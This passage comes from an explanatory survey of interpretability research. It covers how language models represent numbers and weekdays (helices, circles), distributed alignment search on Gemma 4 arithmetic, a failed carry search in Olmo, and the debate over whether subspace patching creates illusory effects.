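If a digit's ten possible values each had a separate direction of equal length, the same edit would lower the old value's strength from 1 to 0.6 and raise the new value's from 0 to 0.4, so the old value would still be stronger. The plane therefore seems to contain more of the information about the digit than it would in such a code. The low rate of exact answers suggests that it doesn't contain all of it, though Levy and Geva also note that some information may have left the token before layer 3.

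### A helix for numbers below 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined circles with a straight line. Zhou and colleagues had already found periodic components in number representations in 2024, as *Close enough?* (2026) recounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation at the token for a as

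h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is the list a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C has one column of d numbers for each of these nine functions. An ordinary helix has one period, so they call this a generalized helix.

To choose the periods, they applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Ten equal and separate directions for the last digit would also produce peaks at 10/3 and 2.5, so this is better evidence about shape than a probe's accuracy. The peak at 2 disappeared when they added the number 361, but later experiments supported this period. They also chose a period of 100, partly because our number system is base 10.

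To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, used linear regression to predict those components from B(a), and mapped the regression coefficients back to the full activation space.

They then replaced the activation for a in a prompt with the fitted point for another number and measured how much the logit of that number's answer rose. As a comparison, they patched in only the first nine principal components of the real activation. Because a comes before b in the prompt, its activation is the same for every b. Each number therefore has a single activation, which is also its centroid, and the comparison is effectively the centroid method at rank nine. The helix has one dimension fewer, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. For GPT-J, the largest effects at any layer were:

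| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect on addition, compared with 73% for the principal components. Components with short periods are generally smaller, so PCA may drop a direction that separates odd from even numbers, even though the last digit of the sum depends on that direction. The principal components did better on three other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the number representations may have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

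The flexibility of nine functions does not by itself explain the helix's causal effect, because a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had none. The model also depends on the helix's directions for addition, since removing them did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

Models may use circles because a line isn't precise enough. A line fitted to GPT-J's number representations had an R² of 0.997, yet adding numbers along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself answered more than 80% of them correctly.

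### Fewer parameters and unseen values

In GPT-J, 100 separate centroids of 4,096 coordinates contain 409,600 numbers, while the nine columns of C contain 36,864. When activations are noisy and each value has the same number of examples, a correct nine-function model also reduces the typical sampling error in a value's position to √(9/100), or 30%, of the error in its centroid. The centroid method would need about 11 times as much data to match it. If the nine-function model is wrong, more data won't remove the error this causes.

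The formula also gives a position for numbers left out of the fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched the other 20%, and it still beat the principal components. This is a meaningful test of the components with short periods, because the fit has to learn where to place the last digit of 47 from numbers such as 17 and 87. It doesn't test numbers outside the range, and the helix probably doesn't continue into three-digit numbers, because GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100. The character-count helix similarly failed beyond the lengths used to fit it.

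### Weekday answers from base-10 sums

Moving a day around its circle changes the model's answer, but this doesn't show how the model computes that answer. The model could rotate the point around the circle, or it could convert the day to a number and add. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

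They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. At the last token, they could patch the starting month and the number of months separately just before layer 18's MLP, and patch the answer just after it. But circular probes with period 7 or 12 didn't work reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, probes trained only on ordinary sums found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, even on weekday and month questions.

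The strongest evidence comes from patching between tasks. Patching the answer subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt made the model write the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never wrote a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers. Patching from additions into month questions produced the expected months about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

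Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in this MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the circles. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 92% to 41% on weekday questions.

The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Patching worked best with Monday numbered 5, while steering along the circles worked best with Saturday numbered 0 and therefore Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results and admit they can't explain them. They also had to enlarge the circles tenfold for steering to work, and its success varied between prompts. The neuron ablation doesn't depend on any numbering, so it is better evidence that weekday questions use the same adder.

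These results are compatible with the earlier intervention on the weekday circle because that intervention changed the day at its own token, before the model copied it to the last token. The circle can be a faithful subspace for the input even if the model does the addition in other directions.

Circles with the same period can also lie in different planes. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), the results of additions and subtractions begin to form a circle by last digit at layer 35, but Fourier planes with compatible information at layers 42 to 44 align only weakly. Not every model that learns to add has such a circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained circular probes for the last digit on the token embeddings of two models. The probes were 84% accurate for the model trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11% accurate, close to chance, for the model trained on three-digit addition.

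### The space between the days

A circle also has points between Monday and Tuesday, but they may not mean anything to the model. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, the words "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. When the prompt asked for an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Moving it equally far outside the weekday plane, in the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction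 by more than an hour.

In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring, not around it towards the other day. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations steadily around the ring at layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of this uneven change comes from the output vocabulary, which has separate tokens for the seven days, but a weaker version remained after they excluded those tokens.

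Gupta and colleagues' test on web text also matters for choosing the offset. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 ring radii from their average. When the researchers put each of the seven days in turn at the end of each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. The preceding text therefore mostly moves the whole ring without turning it. As a result, a probe with one fixed centre can misread the angle even if its plane is right. Patching between two prompts that differ only in the day avoids this problem because the shift cancels out.

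### Choosing a shape, and values with no order

A safer approach is to compare several shapes on the same activations. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) tests shapes that include lines, logarithmic lines, circles, semicircles and clusters. For each shape, it sets how far apart each pair of labels should be and looks for a projection of the activations with those distances. However, different shapes often have similar scores, so the best score alone is weak evidence for that shape.

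For values with no order, such as languages, any arrangement on a line or circle would be arbitrary. Smooth curves through the centroids, like those in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), have the same problem, since they need an order or coordinates for the values. The neutral assumption, that all pairs are equally far apart, doesn't reduce the rank, because K equally distant points need all K − 1 available dimensions.

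## Arithmetic answers in Gemma 4: learning a subspace from interventions

With centroids, probes and fitted circles, the researcher first finds a subspace and then tests whether patching it changes the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the patch's effect on the output as the training signal. It starts from random directions and adjusts them until swapping their coordinates between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. A subspace found this way has already passed a causal test on its training pairs, so it should be judged mainly by how well it works on other inputs.

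### From a hypothesis to a loss

The hypothesis specifies a variable, where the model stores it, and how the output depends on it. For arithmetic, the hypothesis could be that the activation at the last token of the prompt contains the result, and that the model outputs the number stored there. If so, copying the result from any problem (the donor) into any other (the base) should make the model answer the base problem with the donor's result.

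To copy it, we use the subspace patch from the first section, with a d × k matrix R in place of U:

h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)

Here h_b is the base activation and h_d the donor activation. The loss is the negative log probability of the predicted answer after the patch, averaged over many pairs:

loss = −average of log P(predicted answer | base prompt, h′)

Gradient descent changes R to lower this loss and leaves the model's weights alone.

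The columns of R must stay orthonormal (RᵀR = I). Without this constraint, training could lower the loss by exaggerating the difference between the two activations. Suppose the base activation is h_b = (1, 2, 5), the donor activation is h_d = (4, 6, 0), and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinates along R are 2.2 for the base and 7.2 for the donor, so the patch adds 5R = (3, 4, 0) to the base. The result, (4, 6, 5), has the donor's coordinate along R and otherwise matches the base. If R were twice as long, the same formula would add four times as much and give (13, 18, 5), far beyond both activations.

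Now suppose the base prompt is "17 + 35 =", with the answer 52, and the donor prompt is "40 + 31 =", with the answer 71. A model that writes one digit at a time should respond to the patch with 7 and then 1, so the loss for this pair is

−log P(7) − log P(1 after 7)

With the initial random directions, these probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.10, for a loss of 6.2. If training raises them to 0.95 and 0.85, the loss falls to 0.21. During training, the model receives the 7 before it predicts the next digit, even if it would have written a 5.

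The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted output. In the strict version for arithmetic, the model writes the whole number freely, so if the predicted answer is 71, both 51 and 72 count as failures. Chance accuracy is about 1% with 100 possible answers but 50% or more in a yes-or-no task, so accuracies from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

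*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to replace a brute-force search that matched each variable with a group of neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of dimensions. It does this by gradually sharpening a soft boundary between the coordinates to copy and those to keep.

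Copying a direction can change a variable that copying a single neuron does not, as in a tiny network built by Geiger and colleagues. The network has two inputs, p and q, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. For the base (0, 1) and the donor (1, 1), copying p should change the output to "true". Copying the first neuron gives the values 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to only 1.54, so someone who patched only neurons would wrongly reject the hypothesis that the network encodes p. Copying along the direction that encodes p gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the output changes to "true".

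### Four routes to the same number

*Beyond the Readout* applies DAS to Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images and processes both in the same 3,840-dimensional residual stream. The researchers used 5,050 additions and 5,050 subtractions of whole numbers, all with answers from 0 to 99. They presented each problem both as text and as an image of the same characters, which gave four conditions. Gemma had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Comparisons between text and images used only problems that it solved in both formats.

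They patched the activation at layer 43, at the last token before the answer. This token comes after the entire problem in both formats, whereas an earlier text token, such as the plus sign, has no counterpart in the image. Patches in layers 42 to 45 had strong effects in every condition.

To choose the rank, they compared 16, 22 and 32 dimensions. They selected 22 as the smallest that kept at least 90% of the 32-dimension accuracy in all four conditions. With 16 dimensions, two conditions fell below that threshold. The choice depends on the threshold and the three sizes tested, so 22 isn't necessarily the number of dimensions that Gemma uses for numbers.

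They then trained a separate subspace for each condition, using up to 4,096 pairs and three random seeds. On new problems, Gemma wrote the predicted number after 83% of patches for text addition, 86% for text subtraction, 75% for image addition and 69% for image subtraction. Nearly all of the answers to these problems must still have occurred in training, since only 100 answers are possible.

The choice of location also made success likely. At layer 43 the model is only a few layers from outputting its answer, which it does from this token, so we would expect the result to be there in some form. The useful finding is that 22 of 3,840 directions are enough to change the answer most of the time.

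### How much of the subspace is periodic

The helix fits in the previous section suggest that these directions may span the Fourier planes, in which numbers form circles. To test this, the researchers rotated the columns of R so that they were ordered from most to least aligned with those planes, then patched only some of them. The 11 most aligned directions in Gemma recovered 23% of the full subspace's effect, compared with 84% for 11 directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

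Two differences complicate this comparison. Eleven directions made up over two-thirds of Llama's 16-dimensional learned subspace, but only half of Gemma's. The directions also weren't very close to the Fourier planes in either model. Their mean squared cosine with the planes was 13.1% in Llama and 2.6% in Gemma, or angles of roughly 69 and 81 degrees.

Gemma's other 11 directions recovered only 7% on their own, so the two sets of directions recover much less separately than they do together. This can happen because a patch counts as a success only if the model writes the whole predicted number. A patch that moves the activation halfway may leave the old answer slightly ahead and count as a complete failure. The 23% therefore doesn't mean that the directions that recovered it contain 23% of the information about the number.

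Steering directly along the Fourier planes made the intended number the most likely answer in 52% of attempts in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance. Assuming a circle in Gemma would have given a clear picture of the digits in order, but a subspace with little effect on the answer.

### Transfer as a test of reliability

DAS optimizes the subspace only to produce the right output on its training pairs, so critics have argued that it can create an effect instead of finding one already in the model. Testing the subspace in a new setting partly checks for this and also shows how reliable the estimate is.

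Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts that ask it to say "yes" only if an amount lies between two prices. They hypothesized that the model stores whether the amount is above the lower limit. A subspace trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 was 94% accurate, and it reached 95% with limits of $2.51 and $5.51 without retraining. With two variables, one for each limit, the accuracy was 86%. It fell only to 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In a randomly initialized network of the same size, Boundless DAS still found a subspace with up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but that subspace scored 0% in every transfer test.

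The four conditions in Gemma are a harder test, because they change the format of the problem or the operation. The researchers took the subspace trained on condition A and used it to patch activations between two problems in condition B. They measured the share of B's own effect that this recovered:

recovery = (accuracy with A's subspace − accuracy with a random one) / (accuracy with B's subspace − accuracy with a random one)

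The random subspaces come from the leading principal components of B's activations, which makes them a stronger control than directions from the whole residual stream.

Recovery averaged 77% between addition and subtraction in the same format. It averaged 53% between text and images with the same operation, and 45.5% over all pairs that changed the format. Subspaces trained on images averaged 58% recovery in text, compared with 33% for the reverse. From text addition to image addition, recovery ranged from 25% to 36%, depending on the random seeds of the training runs the researchers paired.

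A subspace that predicts the effects of patches well on new problems of the same kind may therefore be only partly reliable in a new context. Two subspaces can also behave more similarly than their directions suggest. In text, the addition and subtraction subspaces had an overlap of 0.45, compared with about 0.006 for unrelated subspaces of this rank.

The researchers then tested whether text and images arrange numbers in the same way along different directions. For a base and a donor, let

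Δz = Rᵀ(h_d − h_b)

be the 22 numbers that describe the change, for example from 52 to 71. They looked for a rotation Q and a single scale α for which αQΔz from the text problems matched Δz from the corresponding image problems. They added the converted change to image activations, and did the same from images to text. On new problems, this gave the following average recoveries between formats:

| Method | Recovery |
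|---|---|
| Reuse the other format's subspace | 53.2% |
| Convert the change by scaling only | 0.6% |
| Convert it by rotation only | 71.8% |
| Convert it by rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Convert it by any linear map | 96.3% |

The researchers put the converted change into the destination's own subspace, which they had already trained with DAS on that condition, so the rise from 53% to 91% doesn't mean that rotation repaired the transferred subspace. Someone with only the text subspace would still have to collect image data and train a second one.

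The failure of scaling alone is also weak evidence that text and images use different directions. Two training runs could find the same subspace with differently rotated columns of R, and copying 22 coordinates from one to the other would fail. Part of the fitted rotation only corrects for this arbitrary choice of columns. Direct reuse doesn't depend on that choice, so its result is better evidence.

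The 91% does support a shared arrangement of numbers, because a scaled rotation did almost as well as a general linear map despite having only 232 free parameters instead of 484. Chaining two maps, one between formats and one between operations, recovered 79.9%, compared with 80.7% for a map fitted directly between the two conditions. The fitted scale was about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the other direction. These are not reciprocals because least-squares fitting shrinks both scales when the match is imperfect. Their ratio implies that changes in images are about 71% as long as those in text.

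### The digit now and the digit next

At the last token of the prompt, Gemma is about to write the first digit of its answer. The learned subspace might therefore contain only the directions that determine this digit, in which case it would carry little information about the number as a whole.

The output layer has one vector for each of the ten digits and computes a digit's score from the dot product of its vector with the final activation. Only the differences between the scores affect which digit scores highest, so the researchers subtracted the mean of the ten vectors from each one, which left the vectors spanning nine dimensions. They then rotated the 22 columns of R so that nine had all the overlap with these dimensions and the other 13 had none. I'll call the nine the readout directions and the 13 the hidden directions.

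Any 22-dimensional subspace contains at least 13 linearly independent directions perpendicular to nine given ones, whatever the subspace represents. The hidden directions therefore had to exist, and only their content and effects are findings about Gemma.

When the researchers removed the digit vectors' directions from the subspace, patching the rest worked in less than 1% of cases in every condition. When they removed nine random dimensions instead, it worked in 34–79% of cases. Patching only the hidden directions gave the complete donor answer in 3–6% of cases. The next experiment shows that the hidden directions do matter, although these results seem to be strong evidence that they hardly do.

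Suppose the base problem has the answer 31, and two donors have the answers 52 and 57. When the researchers copied all 22 coordinates from the donor for 52, Gemma wrote 52 in 80% of cases. When they took the readout coordinates from 52 and the hidden coordinates from 57, it wrote 57 in 69% of cases and 52 in only 4%. The probability of the shared first digit stayed at about 96% under both interventions. With hidden coordinates from an unrelated number, Gemma wrote 57 in only 9% of cases.

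In another run, they supplied the first digit, which both answers shared, and recorded which digit Gemma ranked highest next. In 77.6% of cases, it was the second digit of the number the hidden coordinates came from. They made no further edits, so the effect must have come from the patched token through attention heads in later layers. At the token for the first digit, they compared the change the swap caused along the digit vectors with the natural difference between the two answers. The cosine between this change and the natural difference was 0.11 at layer 44 and 0.72 at layer 45, the first layer where attention could read the edited activations.

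It's less clear whether the model uses the hidden directions for the whole number or just its last digit. When the donors were numbers such as 52 and 67, taking the hidden coordinates from 67 produced 57 in 52% of cases, so in those cases they supplied only the 7. But the hidden coordinates do contain more than the last digit, because after the researchers aligned the conditions, these coordinates identified the correct number among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. The last digit alone would allow at most about 45%, since several candidates can have the same last digit. Random directions perpendicular to the digit vectors reached 38%, so information about the number is also widespread outside the learned subspace.

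Describing the hidden coordinates as "the result of the calculation" may also be too narrow. They had a similar arrangement when Gemma only had to repeat a number from the prompt. It is safer to say that they encode the number Gemma is about to write. Dai and Fan's counting experiments, discussed in an earlier section, had the same ambiguity between a computed value and the answer that expresses it.

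The researchers repeated the main experiments in Ministral-3-14B, using a 32-dimensional subspace at layer 37. Patching the subspace gave the complete predicted answer in only 30–40% of cases. Swapping the hidden coordinates still raised the rate at which the model preferred the other number's second digit from 5% to 39%, and barely changed the first digit. The division between current and later digits therefore appears in this model too, although the learned subspace controls the answer much less well than in Gemma 4.

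### A carry that DAS did not find

An intermediate step in a calculation is harder to find than the final answer. One such step is the carry in column addition, which passes from one column to the next when the digits add up to 10 or more. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to look for this carry in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 Instruct model. He trained one subspace on the version after supervised fine-tuning and another on the fully trained version.

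The problems were designed so that changing a carry should alter exactly one digit. For example, 1142 + 1231 is 2373, and no carry enters the tens column. If a patch from another problem makes the model act as though a carry of 1 had entered that column, it should write 2383, because the tens column then adds up to 8 instead of 7 and still produces no carry for the hundreds.

Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training and 256 to choose among four layers, two token positions and three random seeds. For both versions, the best choice was layer 7, just before the model works on the column in question. On 64 new pairs, the patch produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the earlier version and eight (12.5%) with the final one. The rates were already low on the pairs used for selection, at 3.1% and 9.4%.

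Each learned subspace occupied about half of the 4,096 dimensions. In Wu and colleagues' successful runs on Alpaca, a variable needed only 5–10% of the representation. The much larger subspaces in Olmo suggest that training never converged on a compact carry variable. They also show that DAS can fail to produce the desired effect even when it has enough dimensions.

The failure is evidence that the layers and positions Dalton tried have no carry subspace that this procedure can easily find, but Olmo may still represent the carry. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS can miss a variable that the model represents non-linearly, and that it tests only the hypotheses a researcher thinks of. Olmo may add numbers without using carries in the way the hypothesis assumes. The carry could also be spread over several tokens, or gradient descent may have missed a subspace that exists.

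Dalton's other experiments make it less likely that a poor choice of directions alone explains the result. He tried replacing whole activations at every boundary between layers on a small set of problems, then tested the most promising setting on 64 new pairs. That setting replaced the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before the column calculation, and it never produced the predicted answer. A probe for the incoming carry was also weak. Its accuracy at the end of the prompt was 71–74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value, and it was only 57–61% two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning.

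The written reasoning may be part of the explanation. On ten problems, the earlier version wrote out reasoning that led to a wrong answer, although both versions could answer correctly without it. When Dalton gave both versions this reasoning up to the final answer, the earlier version repeated the mistake on all ten problems and the final version on seven. The models therefore depend heavily on the preceding text. If the text before the patched token states or implies the old carry, later layers can recover it from there, and a patch at one position won't remove it.

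## Indirect object identification: the dispute over subspace patching

DAS searches for directions that change the output when patched, so it may find one that can control the model but isn't normally used by it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this happens in practice and called it an interpretability illusion. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, joined them for the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). He also co-wrote a reply that rejects the word "illusion".

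The main test case is indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". It makes a good test because *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, had already explained how GPT-2 Small does it. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that mostly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it.

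The signal has two values, so a single direction could hold it. Researchers can compare any direction they find with the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but the earlier study found no significant role for it, so something may be wrong if DAS finds the signal there.

### A patch through a dormant unit

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a small network that outputs its own input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the second unit would change the output, but it is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

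Suppose the base input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the donor input is 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). We patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two units equally.

1. The coordinate along v is 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the donor. The whole difference comes from the first unit.
2. The patch adds this difference, 2.83, times v to the base activation, which amounts to adding (2, 2, 0).
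3. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the donor's output.

The third unit still holds the base's value of 1. The output changed because the second unit now holds 2, a value that no input gives it.

| What we patch | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both units, as a plane | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
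| Only the direction v in that plane | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the whole plane has no effect, although the plane contains v. Patching along v alone can't change the difference between the first two units, so it raises both by 2 instead of raising the first by 4.

If the ignored direction has weight cos α and the dormant one sin α, the effect is proportional to cos α × sin α, so it is largest when the two are mixed equally, at 45 degrees.

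### The MLP in layer 8

An MLP in GPT-2 Small expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 hidden neurons, and an output matrix maps these back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Some of those dimensions will vary with the order of the names, because the MLP's input already contains the signal. Other hidden directions can write to the direction the name movers read, even if the MLP never uses them for this task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model.

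They trained one direction on the hidden activations of this MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Each patch came from a sentence with the same two names in the opposite order, so it should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how much the patch reduced the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% closes the gap, and a larger reduction means the model prefers the wrong name.

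They then split each direction into a part that later weights use and an unused part, and patched along each separately. Every direction in the residual stream is used by at least one later layer, so for directions there they defined the used part as the part within the 192 dimensions that three name movers read for their queries.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
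| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Used part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Ignored part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Used part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, patching the used part alone has less than a third of the effect of patching the full direction, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the right name. The used and ignored parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that the small example predicts. The effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces, so using only one dimension doesn't explain it.

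Another experiment provides better evidence. Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights, trained DAS on its hidden activations, and added the patch's effect on its output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found can't reflect anything the real MLP learned, yet it reduced the gap even more than the direction from the real MLP.

The residual direction is their example of a success. It keeps most of its effect when the ignored part is removed. Its cosine with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to write the signal were the only ones whose output along this direction depended on the order of the names. These checks connect the direction to the heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it in the known circuit, which patching alone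 could not do.

Even so, this direction flipped 75% of the answers, while copying the whole residual stream flipped only 55%. Other dimensions may partly counteract the signal, or training may have exaggerated the direction's effect.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier signal can bypass the patch. However, the hidden layer of their small network is also a bottleneck, and the patch along v still works there. Searches in bottlenecks therefore still need the other checks.

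### Factual recall and edited weights

They found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 40 pairs of facts. For example, they patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". For each pair, they trained a direction on an MLP's activations at the last token of the landmark's name. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

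This may explain why ROME, a model-editing method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues had found. ROME adds a matrix to one MLP's output weights. The effect is to add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by the activation's component along one direction.

A patch along one direction changes the MLP's output in nearly the same way as such an edit. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. These interventions also depended on the ignored part. Without it, their scores fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the new answer is certain. An edit can legitimately use a dormant route, since it is supposed to change the model, but its success isn't evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

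### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a sound explanation can also depend on directions that later weights ignore. Earlier layers need not write only to directions that later layers read. In the small network, changing the input moves the activation along (1, 0, 1), and half the squared length of that vector lies in the ignored first unit. If we reject every direction with a large ignored part, we may reject the direction along which the activations vary.

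They apply the splitting test to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the unit's direction splits into a used part and an ignored part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

Patching with the used part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. By this test, the third unit would also be an illusion.

That figure depends on leaving the used part at its length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length one to increase the loss, but the output then becomes 5, so the third unit passes. The illusory direction v also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and keeps more of its effect than the third unit does. The network has only one output, so the used part of every direction points the same way, and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. Their conclusion about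 the small network is therefore right, though their calculation doesn't establish it. The test can be more informative in the MLP, whose output matrix uses 768 dimensions.

They also find the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 92% right, while their own successful alignments in Alpaca reached around 85%. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. The logit gap can also exaggerate an effect, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap without changing the answer.

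GPT-2 Small is usually far from that borderline case. Its average gap is about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing the gap by 46.7% would still leave the right name about six times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this matters because a circuit often spreads one signal over several components, so no single component flips the answer.

The replication by Wu and colleagues supports this argument. They trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and accuracy was 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, which the earlier circuit study had identified as carrying the signal. Together, those two heads reached less than 20%. A low rate of flipped answers is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

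Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The hypothesis was little more than "return the donor's answer", and many directions could satisfy it. They would train on many facts and test on others, and they doubt that these directions would generalize. The indirect object experiment doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences were new.

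### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on most of the observations. The MLP in layer 8 carries little usable information about the order of the names, the residual stream carries much more, and directions like v are probably common. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching can create a variable the model wasn't using. Wu and colleagues attribute the same observations to the ordinary geometry of representations, and think they could even reveal hidden causal structure.

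The disagreement depends partly on what we accept as the parts of a model. If we rotate the axes of the small network, v can become the direction that carries the signal, while one of the other two axes becomes an ignored direction and the other a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in GPT-2 the same rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with activations from other components, and that the boundaries between components are meaningful.

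Another possible interpretation is that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel. In the small network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output from 1 to −3, exactly opposite to the effect of v. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, but their argument implies that it would have to occur in almost every MLP between two communicating components if this interpretation were right.

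The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues' view that the model itself does not use the MLP direction. But the reply is right that stricter standards would have prevented most of the mistaken conclusions. Requiring a high rate of flipped answers on new examples would have ruled out the MLP direction, and probably the factual recall directions too.

### Activations outside the normal range

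*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats the illusion as one case of a wider problem, in which patching creates activations the model never produces. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The paper reports measurable shifts away from normal activations with three common methods: patching with mean differences, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and Boundless DAS.

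Such a shift can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore it. It can be harmful if it activates units that are inactive on normal inputs, or if it has effects only in some contexts. In one constructed example, a patched activation gives the intended class when a context value is below 0.75, but a different class above that. No normal activation would give that other class at a context value below 1. Tests using only context values below 0.75 would not reveal the problem.

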